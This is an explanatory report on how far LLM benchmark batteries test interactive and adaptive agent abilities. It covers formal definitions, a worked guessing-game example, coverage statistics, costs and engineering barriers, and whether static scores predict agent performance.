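# How well benchmarks cover interactive and adaptive abilities in language models

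## What a benchmark battery is, and what makes a task interactive or adaptive

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. For language models, the text-producing programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. One benchmark tests only a narrow range of abilities, so developers run many and publish the scores in a table, with rows for areas such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. A battery is a set of benchmarks whose scores people read together to assess a model's abilities.

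How far to trust that picture depends on what the battery contains. For years the tasks were almost all questions with known answers. Language models now also repair software, fill in forms on websites and process customers' refunds. In this kind of work they take an action, look at the result and decide what to do next. A person can be good at exams and poor at such work, and nobody can rule out the same for models without testing them.

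### Agents, harnesses and environments

A language model that works in this way is an agent. It acts, observes the result and acts again in a loop. *The Landscape of Emerging AI Agent Architectures* (Masterman, Sawtell and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version called ReAct, in which the model writes a thought about the task, performs an action based on that thought, reads the result and repeats these steps until it finishes. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a terminal (the window in which programmers type commands), a website, a game, a database or a simulated office.

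A model by itself only produces text. The harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, its memory and the loop itself, turns "search the order database" into an actual search and returns the result. Anyone who evaluates an agent therefore evaluates the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that the same model becomes a different controller in a different harness, because the harness determines how much of the past the model sees at each step and how many steps pass between an error and the signal that could correct it. The paper concludes that putting a better model in the same harness does not improve the agent's response to errors. That seems too strong, since in a loop like ReAct the model still chooses what to do after reading an error message. The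 weaker claim that a score belongs to the model and harness together is hard to dispute.

An agent's trajectory is the full record of its actions and observations in one attempt. Anthropic distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. For example, a flight-booking agent may end its trajectory by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

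The older question sets are still in use. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, GSM8K has arithmetic word problems, and a model answers each question once. From 2023 on, researchers built benchmarks around environments. AgentBench put models into eight of them, WebArena set 812 tasks on working replicas of websites, and SWE-bench took real bug reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had models fix the software. The change was fairly gradual. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in the original SWE-bench, the experimenters put the relevant code into the prompt and the model wrote its correction as one long answer. The best model, Claude 2, fixed 1.96% of the bugs. Other groups then added a terminal in which the model could search and edit files. On SWE-bench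 Verified, a later selection of the tasks checked by humans, Anthropic reports a rise from 40% to over 80% within one year.

### Static, interactive and adaptive tasks

Tasks can be static, interactive or adaptive. In a static task, the question is fixed and the model's answer doesn't affect what comes next. In an interactive task, the model's actions affect what it observes next. An interactive task is also adaptive if an agent that chooses its actions based on what it observes scores clearly better than any plan fixed in advance.

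A benchmark about an interactive activity can still be static. Mind2Web is about using websites, but *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) classes it as offline. The model sees stored pages from real sites, and the scoring compares the action it predicts with the action a human took. The task is static because the model's choice never changes what it sees next. Zhu and colleagues, however, list Mind2Web among the dynamic, real-world benchmarks, so specialists who survey the field do not always classify these tests the same way.

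Li and colleagues also separate open-loop from closed-loop settings. In an open loop, the agent receives one initial observation and commits to a sequence of actions. Their example is TaskBench, in which a model plans all its tool calls from the user's instruction and gets no feedback from running the tools. In a closed loop, the agent chooses each step based on everything it has done and observed so far. This distinction identifies whether an agent makes new observations as it acts, but we have to compare scores to learn whether those observations help.

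### The formal definition of an agentic task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, make such a comparison. They call a task agentic when the best score with interaction, $S_{\pi}$, exceeds the best score without it, $S_{g}$, by more than a certain share of $S_{\pi}$:

$$\frac{S_{\pi} - S_{g}}{S_{\pi}} > \delta, \qquad \text{where } S_{\pi} = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] \text{ and } S_{g} = \max_{g} \mathbb{E}[R(g(x))]$$

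Here $x$ is an instance of the task, such as a particular fault to repair. An interactive policy $\pi$ picks each action based on what has happened so far. Running the policy produces a trajectory $\tau = \{(a_t, o_t)\}_{t=0}^{T}$, where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $o_t$ is the resulting observation, and $T$ is the last step. A single-forward-pass function $g$ takes $x$ and returns an answer at once, without interacting with the environment. $R$ measures success, for instance 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over instances and chance events in the environment, and each "max" selects the best policy or function. The threshold $\delta$ depends on the task.

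The numerator is how much interaction adds to the score, and dividing by the best interactive score expresses this gain as a share of that score. If the best agent passes 80% of the tasks and the best one-shot answerer passes 20%, the left side is 0.75.

Kim and colleagues add three requirements for an agentic benchmark. Sequential interdependence means that later actions depend on earlier observations, so a one-shot policy cannot score high. Partial observability means that some relevant information is hidden, and the agent must ask or use tools to get it. Adaptive strategy formation means that the agent must revise its beliefs as evidence comes in. Kim and colleagues class GSM8K and MMLU, which lack these properties, as tests of static reasoning.

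According to a footnote, whether a task counts as agentic depends on what current models can do in one step. One could present GSM8K as agentic by giving the model a calculator, but current models do not need one. SWE-bench is agentic now but may stop being so once models can write a correct fix in a single pass.

This footnote is hard to reconcile with the formula, because a maximum over every possible function $g$ does not depend on which models exist. The fault report and the code largely determine what a correct repair is, so some function from them to a repair would get nearly full marks, even if nobody has built it. The footnote makes sense only if $g$ ranges over models that people actually have. Interaction can then help in two ways, by bringing in information that the agent did not have or by sparing the model from working everything out in one pass. Better models reduce the second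 advantage but not the first, because no amount of skill reveals a fact that the task description leaves out.

### The value of adapting

The inequality compares interaction with no interaction at all. Between those extremes lies an agent that works through a prepared list of actions and reads the results only at the end. Write $p$ for such a plan and $S_{p}$ for the best expected score that any such plan can reach, and the numerator splits in two:

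$$S_{\pi} - S_{g} = (S_{p} - S_{g}) + (S_{\pi} - S_{p})$$

The first bracket is what the agent gains from any contact with the environment. The second is the value of adapting, which is the best score obtainable when actions may depend on observations, minus the best score of a plan fixed in advance. The plan fixes every action the agent takes in the environment, but the agent's final answer may use everything it observed while following the plan. A task is adaptive if the second difference is clearly above zero.

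The value of adapting can never fall below zero, because a fixed plan is a special case of an adaptive policy, one that ignores what comes back. *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (2009) makes this observation about the adaptivity gap, a closely related measure from the theory of optimisation under uncertainty. The adaptivity gap is a ratio, while the value of adapting is a difference. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, trace the gap to Dean, Goemans and Vondrák, who studied how to pack a knapsack with items of known worth and uncertain size. A fixed plan sets the order of the items and the stopping point in advance, while an adaptive policy checks how full the knapsack is after each item.

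In the version where overflowing the knapsack forfeits everything, Barak and Talgam-Cohen prove that the worst-case ratio between the best adaptive policy and the best fixed plan lies between 2 and 8.47. A single look into the knapsack can multiply the expected value of the best fixed plan by up to about 1.69, so a little adapting can provide much of the benefit. For benchmarks, the difference is more practical than the ratio because scores run from 0 to 100%, and a ratio becomes meaningless when the fixed plan scores close to zero.

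### A worked example with 16 positions

A target is equally likely to be at any of 16 positions in a row, numbered 1 to 16. The agent has to name the position. It may ask only whether the target lies above a point it chooses, and it may ask up to four times.

With no questions the agent can only guess, and it is right with probability 1/16.

Now suppose the agent submits all four questions together, for example whether the target lies above 3, above 6, above 9 and above 12. The answers divide the row into five stretches and show which one holds the target, and the agent then has to guess within that stretch. A stretch of length $L$ holds the target with probability $L/16$, and a guess inside it is right with probability $1/L$, so each stretch adds 1/16 to the chance of success whatever its length, for a total of 5/16. No other choice of points does better, because four cuts cannot make more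 than five stretches.

In the final case, the agent asks one question at a time. It first asks whether the target lies above 8. If so, it asks about 12, and if not, about 4. Each answer halves the number of candidates, from 16 to 8 to 4 to 2 to 1, so after four questions the agent can name the position with certainty. The value of adapting is 1 − 5/16 = 11/16. Interaction without adapting added 5/16 − 1/16 = 4/16, and the two add up to interaction's total gain of 15/16.

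In the middle case, the agent submits all its questions at once. This task is interactive because the agent's choice of questions affects what it learns, but it is not adaptive because the agent can't choose a question after seeing an answer.

More generally, a fixed list of $k$ questions gives a probability of $(k+1)/16$, and $k$ questions chosen in turn give $2^k/16$, up to a maximum of 1.

| Questions allowed | Best fixed list | Best when chosen in turn | Value of adapting |
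|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/16 | 2/16 | 0 |
| 2 | 3/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 8/16 | 4/16 |
| 4 | 5/16 | 16/16 | 11/16 |
| 8 | 9/16 | 16/16 | 7/16 |
| 15 | 16/16 | 16/16 | 0 |

With 15 questions, a fixed list covers every boundary between neighbouring positions, so an agent that never adjusts its questions does as well as one that searches cleverly. A generous step limit in a benchmark can remove the advantage of adapting in the same way.

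The value of adapting also depends on which questions the rules permit. *The power of adaptivity in source identification with time queries* (2020) explains that binary search has an advantage because its questions are narrow. If the agent may ask any yes-or-no question, it can write the position as four binary digits and ask for each digit. These four fixed questions always find the target, so the value of adapting drops to zero. The left side of Kim and colleagues' inequality nevertheless stays at 15/16, because a guess without questions is still right only once in 16 times. Their formula alone therefore doesn't distinguish the two cases, though their requirement that later actions depend on earlier observations would, at least for the questions.

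On a real benchmark nobody can compute either maximum, but an experimenter can run the same system with and without replanning. *VLCP* (2026) does this with a robot-control system in which a model writes the control code. It compares letting the system rewrite its code during an attempt with querying it only once, at the start. The simulator, tasks, model and budget of attempts stay the same, so only replanning can explain a gap between the two conditions. The gap measures how much replanning helps that system. It can be larger than the value of adapting, because a better fixed plan may exist, or smaller, because the system may replan badly.

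The distinction matters because an agent that never changes its plan can still score high on an interactive task where adapting has little value. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, hold that a task should be solvable if and only if the agent has the ability in question. By that standard, only tasks where adapting has clear value can support the claim that an agent adapts.

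### Four demands that interaction can make

A large value of adapting shows that observing helps the agent, but not what the agent has to do with what it sees. Interaction can place four separate demands on an agent, and a battery may test one thoroughly while omitting the others. Small changes to the 16-position game illustrate each demand.

The plain game only requires the agent to use feedback. It knows the rules and the target doesn't change, but the agent has to use each answer to choose its next question. A programming agent is in much the same position when it runs the tests, reads which ones failed and edits the code accordingly.

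Discovering unknown rules is harder. Suppose the answers come as a green or a red light and nobody has told the agent which colour means "above". The agent can find out by first asking about a point below the whole row, where it already knows the true answer. It can then find the target with four more questions. Li and colleagues describe an environment by its state, a rule for how actions change the state, and a rule for what the agent sees. In the plain game the agent lacks only the state, but here it also lacks one of the rules, which it has to learn by acting.

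The answers may also come from a partner with their own knowledge, mistakes and aims. *Resolution Limits of 20 Questions Search Strategies for Moving Targets* (2021) describes two classic variants of the guessing game: Ulam allowed the answerer a limited number of lies, and Rényi made each answer false with a certain probability. An agent can handle Rényi's random errors by repeating questions and counting the answers, but if a partner chooses when to mislead, the agent needs to consider what that partner is trying to do. Partners can also act. In Li and colleagues' formal description, when several parties act at once, the next state depends on their joint action. An agent that plans as if it were alone will therefore plan wrongly.

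Finally, the world may change by itself. If the target moves one place left or right after every answer, an agent that has just learned the target is above 8 can no longer rule out position 8, and its old observations become less useful while it thinks. This is different from randomness in the results of the agent's own actions. In Frozen Lake, a grid game that Li and colleagues cite, the agent can slip on the ice and land on the wrong square, but nothing moves until the agent does. A live website changes its content and opens pop-up windows whether or not the agent has clicked.

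## What current batteries cover, and why interactive tasks are scarce in them

Someone has to go through a battery's tasks and count how many place each of the four demands on an agent. Researchers have mostly counted tasks by subject, such as law or programming. Counting them by how models interact with them leads to different conclusions about what the battery covers.

### Computing coverage

A battery's coverage is the share of activities on a stated list that its tasks involve. Measuring it requires choosing the list, labeling each task with the activities it involves, and counting the activities that have at least one task.

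Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, took their lists from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. Their domain list has 23 job families, such as management or legal work, which branch into occupations and then into the tasks that people in those occupations perform. Their skill list starts from four broad kinds of activity (taking in information, mental processes, interacting with others, and producing output) and branches into 41 specific ones, such as "getting information". They define coverage as

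$$c(\mathcal{E}, T) = \frac{|\varphi(\mathcal{E})|}{|P(T)|}$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of benchmark tasks, $T$ is one of the two lists arranged as a tree, $P(T)$ is the set of all branches in that tree, and $\varphi$ is the labelling step, which returns the branches that the tasks reach. A language model, GPT-5, did the labelling. It read each task's instructions next to the whole list and named every branch that applied.

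Coverage depends heavily on how finely the branches are divided. The published domain figures are all multiples of 1/23, so they evidently count job families rather than occupations. WebShop's 12,251 shopping tasks cover two families, or 8.7% of the domain list, while GDPval's 220 tasks, drawn from many professions, cover eleven, or 47.8%.

### What 43 agent benchmarks cover

Wang and colleagues collected 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They included a benchmark if it requires the system to repeatedly observe and act in an environment, and if at least some of its tasks resemble real work. Labelling every task would have been expensive, so they sampled the large benchmarks five tasks at a time until further samples added almost no coverage. This left 10,288 tasks, which they compared with employment and pay across 1,016 US occupations.

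Together the tasks cover 13 of the 23 job families on the domain list (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 skills on the skill list (85.4%). The skill figure is higher because activities like getting information occur in almost every job, and a single task can involve several skills. Even an excellent battery would cover less than 100% of the domain list, since it includes manual trades that a software agent cannot practise.

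How the tasks are spread over the job families is more revealing. Most of them are in computing and mathematics, which employs 7.6% of US workers. Some other families do most of their work on computers and hardly appear:

| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

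The shares refer to 19,179 examples, more than the 10,288 sampled tasks, probably because a task is counted once for every family it falls under, and most tasks fall under more than one. If so, the 43 benchmarks together contain about 60 legal examples.

The benchmarks cover skills just as unevenly. Two skills, getting information and working with computers, take up a large part of the benchmark tasks but account for only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, when each occupation is weighted by the activity's importance in it. (The paper also gives their combined share as under 5%, although these figures add up to 5.5%.) Interacting with others, one of the four broad kinds of activity, gets very little coverage, although it is part of most jobs. Only two of the 43 benchmarks, Sotopia and STSS, are mainly about social situations. Wang and colleagues also analysed records of agents at work and found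 that they struggled to coordinate with others, particularly on simpler tasks. An average score across all the benchmarks therefore gives little weight to something agents do badly.

One defence of the concentration on programming is that software is useful in nearly every field, so better programming agents may speed up other work too. Wang and colleagues accept this but argue that general programming tests miss much of what is specific to other fields. A battery also doesn't have to match the labour market, but it does need enough tasks of a given kind to support a claim about that kind of work. Sixty legal examples scattered over dozens of benchmarks with different rules don't support any claim about legal agents.

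The pattern is similar when static benchmarks are included. To help a bank compare models, Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, assigned 452 public benchmarks to O\*NET's 41 work activities, making 1,750 assignments in total, or about four per benchmark. Processing information and making decisions are among the activities with the most benchmarks, while physical and managerial activities have none. Hudson labelled whole benchmarks and Wang and colleagues labelled individual tasks, so their totals are not comparable, but both found almost no coverage of management.

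### How much a coverage figure can be trusted

A language model assigned most of the labels from short task descriptions. Wang and colleagues had people check a sample of 90 tasks, and agreement was 90.9% on domains and 89.3% on skills. Many of the disagreements came from vague tasks such as "Build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media or to computing. Correcting errors at this rate could not make a programming-heavy collection balanced. The errors matter more for rare categories, because correcting a few dozen labels could double the number of legal examples or remove most of them.

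A more serious weakness is that coverage ignores how many tasks each job family has. A battery of 1,000 tasks, with 988 about programming and the other 12 from 12 different job families, would have a domain coverage of 13/23, or 56.5%. A battery with 77 tasks in each of the same 13 families would score the same, because one task is enough to mark a family as covered. A task that touches three families marks all three. Coverage also depends on whether the list contains job families or occupations. If each of those 12 tasks belongs to a single occupation, they cover 12 of the 743 occupations in which Wang and colleagues found computer work, or 1.6%.

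The label also describes a task's subject matter rather than what the model has to do. Hudson's mapping counts MMLU towards an activity called "Judging the Qualities of Objects, Services, or People". This is reasonable as a description of subject matter, since some questions do call for such judgements. But a model can answer every question correctly without interacting with anyone, asking a follow-up question or revising its judgement of a person, so the mapping isn't evidence that anyone has tested the activity itself.

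Labelling agent tasks by their instructions has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues draw on an older framework that divides task complexity into the number of steps, the dependence between steps, and uncertainty or change in the environment. They measure only the number of steps, because the other two are hard to estimate from a task description. But those two determine whether a task is adaptive. For example, the instruction "refund this customer's order" is the same whether or not the customer changes her mind halfway through.

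The choice of which abilities to list also limits the result. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) sort what benchmarks demand into eleven abilities, including planning, code generation, tool calling and recovery from errors. They mark recovery from errors as necessary in all four of the agent benchmarks they study but in only two of the 19 static ones, DebugBench and LiveCodeBench, both about code. None of the eleven abilities is exploration, dealing with another party or responding to change, so a battery could cover all eleven and still place only one of the four demands on an agent, recovery from errors.

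### Counting by form of interaction

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest recent catalogue that labels benchmarks by form of interaction. Harbor is software for running agents in isolated environments. Shi and colleagues converted more than 80 benchmarks to its format, so that any agent Harbor supports can attempt them, and gave each benchmark one of three labels. An agentic benchmark assumes repeated interaction with an environment, multi-step reasoning or feedback from tests. In a non-agentic benchmark, the model answers from the prompt alone, and tools would not meaningfully change what the test measures. Modified-agentic benchmarks, mostly programming tests, began as non-agentic, but giving the model access to files or letting it run code changes the scores.

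The catalogue of finished conversions labels 57 benchmarks outside security and multimedia:

| Subject area | Agentic | Modified | Non-agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 12 | 4 | 5 |
| Scientific research | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Assistants, tools and web research | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Professional work | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Data analysis | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Knowledge and long documents | 0 | 0 | 5 |
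| Total | 28 | 9 | 20 |

About half of the benchmarks that Shi and colleagues chose are agentic. The proportion among all public benchmarks is probably lower, because they wanted to build a tool for evaluating agents and chose benchmarks with that in mind. Of the 28 agentic benchmarks, 12 are about software engineering.

Law shows how counting benchmarks by subject differs from counting them by form of interaction. The only legal benchmark in the table, LawBench, has 1,000 tasks on Chinese law covering statutes, legal reasoning and the prediction of case outcomes. It covers the subject well, but it is non-agentic, so it doesn't test a legal agent that has to request a missing document or respond to the other side. Wang and colleagues note that many other fields neglected by agent benchmarks also have good static tests of their smaller subtasks.

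The labels are somewhat uncertain. KUMO is a reasoning game in which the model takes actions, sees the outcomes and works out a hidden truth within a limited number of moves. It is close to the guessing game with 16 positions and is interactive by any ordinary definition, yet the catalogue labels it non-agentic. LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, has the same label, but Wang and colleagues include it among their 43 agent benchmarks. Shi and colleagues state that every agentic benchmark comes with its own agent or one that Harbor supports, but the catalogue lists four of them, including SWE-bench Pro, as designed for a bare model. Relabelling these benchmarks would change the total only slightly and leave the general proportions intact.

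A harder problem is that "agentic" doesn't mean adaptive. A task that requires several steps and a file system meets the definition even if adapting doesn't help. At most 28 benchmarks in that group are therefore adaptive, apart from mislabelled ones like KUMO, and the catalogue doesn't show how many of the 28 are.

Published results also depend on which benchmarks get run. Shi and colleagues tested eight models on 54 benchmarks and, for lack of computing resources, left out nine others whose conversions were finished. The catalogue lists six of those nine as agentic, three as modified and none as non-agentic. They also lacked the computing power and time to run OSWorld, in which an agent operates a desktop computer, Tau3-Bench, in which it serves a simulated customer, and TextArena, a collection of interactive games. They left out some tests of knowledge and long documents too, such as CL-Bench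 and LoCoMo, but the results still cover fewer interactive tests than the catalogue contains.

### How a composite score weights interactive tests

Many readers see only a single number that combines a battery's scores. The weights then decide how much an interactive test counts, and a reasonable rule can push it down. Hudson's index gives benchmark $b$ the weight

$$w_b = \text{disc}_b \times \text{coverage}_b \times \text{recency}_b$$

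Discrimination is how far apart the best recent models score on the benchmark. Recency is how new the models with reported scores are. "Coverage" here, unlike elsewhere in this report, means the share of models from the past twelve months that have a score on the benchmark. Hudson scales each factor so that the best benchmark gets 1. The index treats each benchmark as a series of contests between pairs of models, as in chess ratings, and the weight sets how much a win changes the ratings.

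Suppose a static benchmark and an expensive interactive one both score 0.9 for discrimination and 0.9 for recency. Developers report the static one for most models, so its coverage is 0.8, and the interactive one for few, so its coverage is 0.1. The static benchmark's weight is then 0.648 and the interactive one's is 0.081, so a win on the static benchmark moves the ratings eight times as much. A benchmark gets zero weight if fewer than three recent models have a score on it. Hudson acknowledges that the rule penalises specialised tests with few reported results, and it penalises expensive ones for the same reason.

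Discrimination works in the other direction, because an old question set's weight falls towards zero once all the leading models score near the top. Hudson shows this happening to HumanEval and MBPP, two early sets of short programming exercises, while SWE-bench Verified still separated the best models in 2026. Saturation thus moves weight towards agent tests that most developers report, such as SWE-bench, but rarely reported ones still get little weight. A new test with simulated customers or changing conditions begins with few scores and little influence, which gives developers little reason to run it.

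### Cost per task

Song and colleagues estimated what one task costs to run with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The median across 19 static benchmarks is 0.9 cents. The four agent benchmarks cost between 38 cents and 1.89 dollars per task, roughly 40 to 200 times as much. An agent calls the model again at every step, and each call usually includes the record of the task so far, so long tasks become expensive quickly. Long inputs also make static questions more expensive. LIFBench, which tests how well models handle long texts, costs about 12 cents per item.

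Multiplying by the number of tasks gives the price of one complete run:

| Benchmark | Kind | Tasks | Dollars per task | Dollars per full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | agent | 500 | 1.19 | 595 |
| SWT-Bench | agent | 430 | 0.98 | 421 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | agent | 102 | 1.89 | 193 |
| GAIA | agent | 165 | 0.38 | 63 |
| MMLU | static | 28,084 | 0.006 | 169 |
| GPQA | static | 2,384 | 0.009 | 21 |
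| HumanEval | static | 164 | 0.004 | 0.7 |

The gap looks smaller in these totals than in the prices per task, and a full run of MMLU costs more than a full run of GAIA. Song and colleagues write that evaluating one model can cost thousands of dollars, but by their figures one full run of the most expensive of the four benchmarks costs about $600. Reaching thousands takes a more expensive model, several benchmarks or repeated attempts.

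However, agent tests are commonly repeated because agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Shi and colleagues ran 16 combinations of model and harness three times each on 6,627 tasks. These roughly 318,000 attempts cost more than $300,000 in total, or around a dollar each. A large AI company can easily afford this, but a university group usually can't. Cost therefore explains why outsiders run few agent tests and run them on subsets of the tasks, but it explains less well why AI companies report so few kinds of agent tests.

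The expense also encourages people to look for substitutes, since there would be little reason to pay for expensive tests if cheap ones gave the same information. Song and colleagues propose predicting agent scores from a small selection of static questions, and Shi and colleagues find that many benchmarks rank models in much the same order.

### Engineering work

A static benchmark needs questions, answers and access to a model. An agent benchmark also needs an environment that starts in the same state every time, tools that work, and a program that checks the result. Song and colleagues rate the setup effort as high for all four agent benchmarks, low for 16 of the 19 static ones, and medium for the other three.

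The work multiplies because each benchmark traditionally has its own way of connecting to an agent, so $m$ benchmarks and $n$ agents may require $m \times n$ connections. A common format reduces this to $m + n$, one for each benchmark and one for each agent. In May 2026, Harbor supported 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks with about 100 connections instead of at least 1,760.

Each of those hundred still takes a lot of work that a file of multiple-choice questions doesn't require. Shi and colleagues put every conversion through an automatic review, a review by trained people and a final approval, and the reviewers left more than 10,000 comments. SpreadsheetBench depended on software that runs only on Windows, so the team rebuilt that part, and it also made 11 corrections to the scoring program. CyberGym, a security benchmark, requires 3,014 stored environments totaling about 10 terabytes.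 The team checked CyberGym's reference solutions on only ten tasks.

### Automatic checking

Most benchmarks score results with a program, since human graders are slow, expensive and don't always agree. This favours tasks whose results a program can check. It can check a software repair by running tests, but the correct outcome of a management decision is harder to specify, and the consequences may take months to appear. Wang and colleagues conclude that methodological convenience shapes benchmarks more than employment or economic value does, because designers tend to choose tasks with instructions that are easy to write and results that are easy to verify. They infer this from the pattern of coverage and did not ask designers about their reasons. Still, the explanation fits the pattern well. Pay cannot explain why designers concentrate on programming, because management is among the best-paid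 fields and has few tasks.

The same preference also makes interactive tasks less common within a subject. A program that checks the final state of a database can verify whether a refund went through, but not whether the agent first asked the customer a sensible question, unless the designer has made the correct outcome depend on the customer's answer. Designers can do this, but every additional branch needs its own expected result and check.

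Automatic checks can also reject correct solutions, which makes a model look less capable than it is. While selecting tasks for a smaller benchmark of especially hard problems, Shi and colleagues had people examine candidates on which the leading models mostly failed. About a third of the hardest candidates were broken. One task from SWE-bench Pro required exact identifiers and log messages that were missing from the instructions, so a correct repair failed. A benchmark for translating programs into Rust required one set of function signatures and rejected other correct translations. When an agent has more freedom in how it reaches a goal, the check has to allow for more acceptable results.

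### Reproducibility

Researchers want a test to give the same model the same score next year, which is difficult when the environment keeps changing. Results can change even on benchmarks that seem stable. Shi and colleagues found a task in a multilingual version of SWE-bench whose result depended on the calendar year. In GSO, where agents have to make software run faster, 13 of the 102 reference solutions failed the benchmark's own test because running times vary between runs.

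The remedies tend to make environments more static. Shi and colleagues recommend fixing the exact version of every software component and keeping network calls and time-based randomness out of the scoring. They also restrict internet access where an agent could otherwise look up the published answers. These rules are good for comparing models, but a frozen website no longer changes its layout or sells out of a product while the agent is shopping.

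Harbor's format also discourages interactive tasks, though less obviously. Every task consists of instructions, an environment, tests and a reference solution, and the solution should pass the tests every time. For programming tasks, this solution is typically a script that runs a fixed list of commands regardless of the output. A task with such a solution may still reward adapting, because the script's writer may have known facts that the agent has to discover. In the guessing game, for example, "name position 11" is a perfect solution whenever the target is at 11. But the script passes reliably only if the environment responds to the same commands in the same way on every run. Tasks with a customer who phrases things differently each time, or a competitor who reacts, fit this requirement badly. The requirement doesn't exclude them, though, since some benchmarks in the catalogue have no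 reference solutions.

### Gaia2's missing events

Gaia2 was one of the few benchmarks in the Harbor experiments in which events are supposed to occur while the agent works. It simulates a set of applications, and some of its scenarios test how an agent handles new events and the passage of time. Four Gaia2 tasks passed the difficulty filters and went to human reviewers. Shi and colleagues found that the converted version of all four never triggered the simulated events that the scoring program needed, so every attempt ran out of time regardless of what the agent did.

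The conversion had passed the usual checks. The reference solutions succeeded on all 800 scenarios, and in a comparison on 100 scenarios, GPT-5 mini scored 6% on both the original benchmark and the converted one. But because the model failed 94% of the tasks on both versions, the conversion could have broken many of them without changing the average. The fault probably didn't show up in the reference solutions because both checks used the conversion's mode for running Gaia2's own agent and reference solutions, while the main experiments used its other mode, which connects standard agents such as Codex or Claude Code. The events may have failed only in that second mode, which neither check tested.

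Four tasks cannot show how many of the 100 Gaia2 scenarios in the main experiments had the same fault, especially since a filter that keeps tasks models fail also keeps broken tasks. In the results, such a fault appears as an agent that waited, did not respond to a change, and scored zero. An agent that was truly unable to respond to changes would leave the same record, so the only way to tell the two apart is to check whether the event occurred.

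## Whether scores on fixed questions predict performance on agent tasks

The shortage of interactive tasks would matter much less if static scores predicted how well models work as agents. There are two reasons to expect that they do. An agent that repairs software has to understand instructions, write code and reason about errors, and static benchmarks test all of these. Larger and better-trained models also tend to be better at nearly everything. Static scores may therefore already provide most of the information that an agent benchmark would.

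### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) made an early version of this case in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of 77 models on eight static benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, and applied principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted combinations of the benchmarks that explain most of the differences between models. The first component, roughly an average of all eight benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together about 97%.

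To predict agent scores, they repeated the analysis on models trained to follow instructions and fitted the curve

$$Y_m \approx h\,\sigma(\beta^\top S_m + \alpha)$$

where $Y_m$ is model $m$'s agent score, $S_m$ lists its values on the three components, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The fit determines the weights $\beta$, the constant $\alpha$ and the ceiling $h$, which usually came out as 1. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to weaker models and used it to predict the best ones on AgentBench and a similar collection called AgentBoard. The predictions were close, although the best models scored more than 10% above the rest. HumanEval's programming exercises had a large weight on both.

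The best models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard, so the result is based on three predictions about two models. The other models included much weaker ones, such as Vicuna and LLaMA-2-Chat, which almost any sensible test would have ranked below GPT-4.

### How PACE predicts agent scores

Song and colleagues' method, PACE, works with individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. They tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, on 44,238 questions from 19 static benchmarks. They also took the models' scores on four agent benchmarks, all obtained with the same harness, OpenHands. In GAIA, the agent answers questions by searching the web and using other tools. The other three are about software: SWE-bench Verified; SWE-bench Multimodal, whose bug reports include images; and SWT-Bench, where the agent writes tests that expose a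 bug.

For each agent benchmark, the procedure sets one model aside and works with the other 13. It computes the rank correlation between these models' results on each static question and their agent scores. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. PACE selects some of its 100 questions for having the strongest correlations. It selects the rest by the product of the correlation and the question's leverage, which measures how much the question contributes to the main patterns of difference between models in the whole pool.

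PACE then fits a linear regression

$$\hat{y}_m = w^\top x_m$$

where $\hat{y}_m$ is the predicted agent score of model $m$, $x_m$ lists its results on the selected questions, and the weights $w$ make the squared errors over the 13 models small. The agent benchmarks have only 102 to 500 tasks each, so the agent scores are themselves uncertain. The fit allows for this by using 300 versions of each score, each computed from a random redraw of the tasks. The two groups of questions give separate predictions, and PACE takes a weighted average of them. Finally it predicts the score of the model set aside and compares the prediction with the real score. Song and colleagues repeat all of this 14 times, so that each model is set aside once.

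With so few models and so many questions, predictions must be tested on models left out of the fitting. If every model answered every question by tossing a coin, about one question in 400, or more than 100 in the whole pool, would still have a rank correlation above 0.8 or below −0.8 with any given ranking of 13 models. Such questions are useless for predicting a new model's performance. Lasso, a standard regression method, had an average error of only 0.5 percentage points when fitted to all 14 models, but 5.7 points on models left out. PACE's error rose only from 2.9 to 3.8 points.

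| Agent benchmark | Average error, in points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

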